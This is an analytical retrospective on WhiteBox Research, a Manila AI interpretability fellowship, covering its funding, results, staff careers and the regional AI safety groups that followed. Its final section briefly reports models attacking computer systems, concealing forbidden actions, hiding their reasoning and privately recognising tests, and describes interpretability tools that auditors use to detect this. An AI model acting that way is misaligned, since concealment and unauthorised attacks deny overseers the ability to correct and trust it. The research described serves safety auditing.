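The second goal had become easier over time. In 2023 the founders wanted three people who could do serious interpretability research, with a place at SERI MATS as one possible test. By the spring of 2024, according to WhiteBox Research, they wanted one fellow in a full-time research fellowship. By the summer, a half-time fellowship was enough, and programmes that don't necessarily require a publication, such as Apart Lab, also counted. The team said this was because getting someone into MATS by the end of the year might be difficult. In July, after the Apart Lab invitations, it raised its forecast of meeting the goal from 52% to 75%. An acceptance counted only if the fellow wouldn't have got in without WhiteBox. This is the right condition, but it is very hard to establish for an informatics olympiad medallist.

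All the forecasts assumed full funding for Cohort 2, but WhiteBox later secured only enough for its cheaper plan, so a strict scorer might exclude them. The team had opened public markets on its 2024 goals on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, so outsiders could disagree with its numbers. Tan later posted final reports on the Manifund grants. These accounted for the spending and linked to a separate retrospective on the cohort, but did not include the forecasts' results.

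### Later careers and the cost per fellow

The later careers that are easiest to trace are those of people around the cohort rather than the fellows. Reynoso wrote in 2024 that his jobs at WhiteBox had led him to spend considerable time on technical AI safety research he would not otherwise have done. He later became WhiteBox's learning director and then a research fellow at Pivotal Research, where he worked on interpretability, according to the announcement of an online *Intro to AI Safety Talk*. Villasis, his teammate in the first hackathon, became president of AI Safety Diliman, an organisation at the University of the Philippines Diliman that trains early-career professionals for alignment research or AI governance. She was also involved in Safe AI Philippines' 2026 policy proposal, *Building Compute Governance Capacity for the Philippines Pax Silica Hub*.

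One of Araujo's reasons for the original grant was that running the programme might produce the experienced people the region lacked. He had expected this of the founders, but it applies at least as well to Reynoso, their teaching assistant. Villasis's career is weaker evidence of WhiteBox's effect, since she had also worked for Condor Global SEA, an AI safety camp for Southeast Asians in Singapore.

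WhiteBox Research reported raising $72,490 in late 2023, or about $5,600 for each of the 13 fellows and $7,200 for each of the ten who reached the research phase. The full cost was higher because a second grant from the Long-Term Future Fund also paid for part of this cohort. In the spring of 2024, the team estimated that it needed another $5,100 for costs such as stipends for fellows and mentors, which would bring the total to about $6,000 per fellow. Some of this money paid for things that later cohorts could reuse, including the exercises and staff training.

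The course's low cost per student is good value only if some students go on to do useful work. If the cohort had produced the three researchers the founders wanted in 2023, the cost per researcher would have been about $24,000. With only one, it would have been over $72,000, slightly more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave Monson for his six months of study.

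## The second cohort and AI safety work in the region, late 2024 to 2026

Two weeks before its first fellowship ended in August 2024, WhiteBox Research still had no money for a second. It wanted $136,240 to fund 3.75 full-time-equivalent staff for nine months from September, or, under a smaller plan, $86,400 to fund 2.75 for eight months. Meta Charity Funders, a circle of donors to effective altruism projects, had turned it down. An application to the Nonlinear Network, which puts AI safety projects in front of donors, had attracted no interest.

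Fourteen donations on Manifund brought in $2,005, and the largest was $575. Tan reported that the money covered part of the staff's September salaries while they evaluated Cohort 1 and began preparing for Cohort 2. The smaller plan cost an average of $10,800 a month, so the donations would have covered less than a week of it.

The Long-Term Future Fund approved $93,200 that September, $6,800 more than the smaller plan required. That was about 98% of the money Tan reported for the new round, and the same fund had paid for most of Cohort 1. The team had said that without funding for the smaller plan it would reconsider its plans and might run WhiteBox on a reduced scale, so Cohort 2 depended heavily on the fund's decision.

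### What changed for Cohort 2

The team rewrote parts of the training exercises. It planned to automate more of the checking and to recruit outside mentors again for the research phase. Some fellows might go on to SPAR, a part-time programme in which newcomers remotely assist AI safety researchers.

WhiteBox also rented an office where fellows from both cohorts could work until May 2025. This was a sensible response to a weakness of the first round. After finishing in August, fellows who wanted to apply to research programmes had no Saturday sessions to attend, yet the team's goals depended on what fellows did in the months after the course. But the lease ran a month longer than the staff funding in the smaller plan.

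Cohort 2 began in late 2024. The team aimed for at least 12 people to complete the training and at least ten to complete the research phase. Only ten people had entered Cohort 1's research phase, so meeting the new targets required either a larger class or fewer dropouts. In the final reports on Manifund, Tan confirmed that the round went ahead and linked to a separate document with some details of its progress, but the reports themselves don't include the class size, projects or results.

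If ten people did finish, the grant came to about $9,300 per person, compared with about $7,200 for each of the ten who reached Cohort 1's research phase. The increase is not surprising for a larger staff with an office, but the team needed better results to justify it, and there is too little evidence to tell whether it got them.

### A round for the whole region

The fellowship's weekly sessions in Manila suited people who lived nearby. In the spring of 2024, Tan described a third round, open to anyone in Southeast Asia, that would probably be a full-time course of one or two months starting around June 2025. By the summer of 2024, the team was considering a full-time bootcamp of two to four weeks and said it could fly people into Manila for it.

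This would have been the first real use of the founders' 2023 argument about cheap rent and easy visas. The format was also realistic, since four weeks at 40 hours a week is 160 hours, about the top of the range for Cohort 1's training phase. Two weeks would have been 80 hours, which is very little for beginners who still need the prerequisites. A course that short would probably have had to admit people with more experience than the first cohort, or leave most of the teaching until after participants had gone home.

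The round depended on the second fellowship going well and on new funding. The team had left the bootcamp out of its 2024 budget, and that smaller budget paid staff only until April 2025. The remaining $6,800 would have covered less than three weeks of normal costs, not counting flights.

It is unclear whether the round took place, as WhiteBox doesn't seem to have published an announcement or results. There are signs that the organisation reached people outside the Philippines, though. According to the speaker notes for AI Safety Diliman's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, Reynoso designed WhiteBox's interpretability curriculum and mentored fellows in the Philippines "and across APAC", the Asia-Pacific region. In 2024 WhiteBox's stated aim was to develop researchers in Southeast Asia, but it later widened this to Asia on its donation page on the fundraising site Every.org.

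These details make some kind of regional programme fairly likely, but it may not have been a bootcamp, since Reynoso could have mentored people in other countries by video call.

### Where the team went

Tan moved to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people find careers in which they can do a lot of good. He finds candidates for organisations that want AI to go well, and now writes about WhiteBox in the past tense. Reynoso has also left WhiteBox.

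The mid-2024 funding proposal lists Urzo as co-founder and strategy director. His work since then seems to have left little public record, though this isn't very informative because he was never the team's main public voice.

WhiteBox has probably stopped running the fellowship in the form it had in 2024, since two of its last three known staff members have left. It doesn't appear to have announced that it closed. Its donation page lists the Players Philanthropy Fund, a Texas charity, as the fiscal host that receives donations on its behalf, but this is weak evidence that WhiteBox is still active, because such a page can stay online long after a project stops work.

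The local effective altruism community was not able to take over. WhiteBox had listed an active community as one of Manila's advantages, but EA Philippines reported that its executive director resigned in January 2024, a month after starting, and that two people working half-time then ran the group. The change in leadership delayed its plans by three or four months, and it had trouble receiving grants because it was not a registered organisation. The group also had more difficulty interesting new people after the pandemic and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major effective altruist donor. Like WhiteBox, it was trying to establish itself with a few people on short grants.

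### Work outside the fellowship

WhiteBox set up a Discord server and invited everyone who had applied to Cohort 1, including the 40 people it rejected. This was an easy way to keep in touch with people who might contribute later.

WhiteBox Research also hosted public talks. On 23 October, almost certainly in 2024, Ayrton San Joaquin spoke at its event *Reflections on AI safety and governance research* to people in Quezon City and on Zoom. The event page shows 36 attendees. San Joaquin is a Filipino researcher who helps write AI safety standards to support the European Union's AI Act. He had studied in Singapore and worked at France's national research centre, and WhiteBox wanted fewer people to need to go abroad as he had.

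Two days after that date, WhiteBox was due to support a 90-minute virtual roundtable with the Advanced Science and Technology Institute of the Philippine Department of Science and Technology (DOST-ASTI). The host was AI Safety Asia, a policy and training non-profit that had already held a similar event in Jakarta. According to DOST-ASTI's *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents Virtual Roundtable on Asia’s Perspective* (2024), participants would discuss whether AI safety should be about "X risks", which threaten humanity's survival, or a wider spectrum of risks.

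WhiteBox's founders came from a community that worries mainly about catastrophe, while a government department also has to deal with fraud, lost jobs and unreliable public services. The roundtable gave the very small non-profit some contact with officials. But the notice came out two weeks before the event and gave no details of WhiteBox's support, so it is poor evidence that the team influenced policy.

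### Who does this work now

AI Safety Diliman has the clearest personal links with WhiteBox. The group's president, Villasis, was Reynoso's hackathon teammate, and Reynoso spoke at its introductory talk in Quezon City, which 25 people attended. The group is new and has been inviting people to express interest in a fellowship.

AI Safety Diliman gets its money through different channels, however. Kairos, a non-profit that supports AI safety groups, backs it, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is its fiscal sponsor. The group also made a different case for AI safety in its introductory talk. It said the Philippines imports AI systems whose training it doesn't control, and then has to deal with consequences such as biased hiring software, election deepfakes and content moderation that misunderstands local context. The group wants Filipinos to work out which risks matter most in their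 country and how to govern imported systems.

This is easier to explain to a Filipino student than a list of open problems about neurons. It also gives people a reason to do the work in the Philippines, which the case for interpretability never quite did. A researcher can study a neuron in GPT-2 equally well from London, but understanding how a hiring system treats applicants in Manila takes some local knowledge. But national rules may do little about the most dangerous behaviour of a model that a foreign company trains and runs. Addressing that behaviour still requires technical researchers, and Reynoso's involvement suggests that AI Safety Diliman hasn't abandoned them.

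AI Safety Asia arose separately, and nothing suggests that it took its methods from WhiteBox. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) dates its founding to 2024. At the time of the Manila roundtable, DOST-ASTI described AI Safety Asia's purpose as reducing catastrophic AI risks through better safety and governance in Asia. By August 2025 the emphasis had moved to making Asia a world leader in safe and responsible AI innovation. The newer wording probably appeals more to governments that want the economic benefits of AI, but it is less clear about which dangers the organisation considers most serious.

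Singapore has its own community organisation, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which does not appear to have grown out of WhiteBox. The city also has a government-backed AI Safety Institute at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). NTU's *TAISP Talk on Mechanistic Interpretability with Clement Neo* (2025) names Neo, one of the outside mentors for Cohort 1, as a researcher there and describes a talk he gave to students on the university's Turing AI Scholars Programme. His expertise did not come from WhiteBox, since he was working on neurons in GPT-2 before the fellowship existed. But his career shows that an interpretability researcher can now find a job in Southeast Asia, which was much less certain when WhiteBox's founders asked for funding in 2023.

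Other regional efforts concentrate on governance. AI Singapore, a national AI programme, and a Philippine industry association held another roundtable in Manila in July 2025. Norhashim and Chen (2025) complain in *ASEAN Regional AI Governance Roundtable* that discussions of responsible AI usually involve too few countries and rarely go beyond general principles. Kraprayoon (2025) argues in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement* that the region is still shut out of important conversations about AI governance, and recommends that its governments build local research capacity. WhiteBox was trying to supply some of that capacity. Much of the later activity has instead gone into policy work, which needs less specialised training and helps governments sooner.

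### The choice of interpretability, three years later

The people whose work WhiteBox taught from have since changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Smith and seven co-authors in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The co-authors include Nanda, who wrote the list of 200 problems, and McDougall, who advised WhiteBox. The team now chooses problems that stand in the way of advanced AI going well and on which it has an advantage over other researchers, and it measures progress by experiment.

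Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, by splitting them into components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to get.

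Lindsey's reasons are mostly about how much safety work now needs interpretability. Developers have been able to catch some bad behaviour by reading what a model writes while it reasons, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Both problems call for white-box methods, which examine a model's internal activity as well as its outputs.

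Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed one such method. An activation is a list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at some point in its computation. They trained two copies of a language model to pass it through ordinary text:

activation → written description → reconstructed activation

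The first copy writes the description, and the second uses only that description to rebuild the original numbers. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate. The procedure doesn't directly require the descriptions to be readable or true, but they became more informative as training went on. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. They corroborated these findings with independent methods.

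A WhiteBox fellow who had learned to patch activations could still contribute here, because a fluent description of a model's thoughts can be wrong, and someone has to check whether changing the supposed thought changes the behaviour. The fellows practised the same kind of test on "has" and "have". The 200 problems look less useful as preparation now that both teams have moved away from trying to explain a model completely.

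The newer work also favours people with access to the strongest models. Someone in Manila can't inspect the activations of an unreleased Claude model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by publishing their training code and trained versions for popular open models. They also found that AI agents given the method could investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and did better than agents without it. AI agents may therefore take over some of the routine work that junior researchers might once have learned on.

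In 2024 the WhiteBox team was considering teaching evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, because demand for that work was high. Its fellows had placed third in a hackathon with an evaluations project. Interpretability and evaluation were fairly separate subjects for a beginner then, but auditors now use them together, so a course that taught both would probably have stayed useful longer than one built around Nanda's list.
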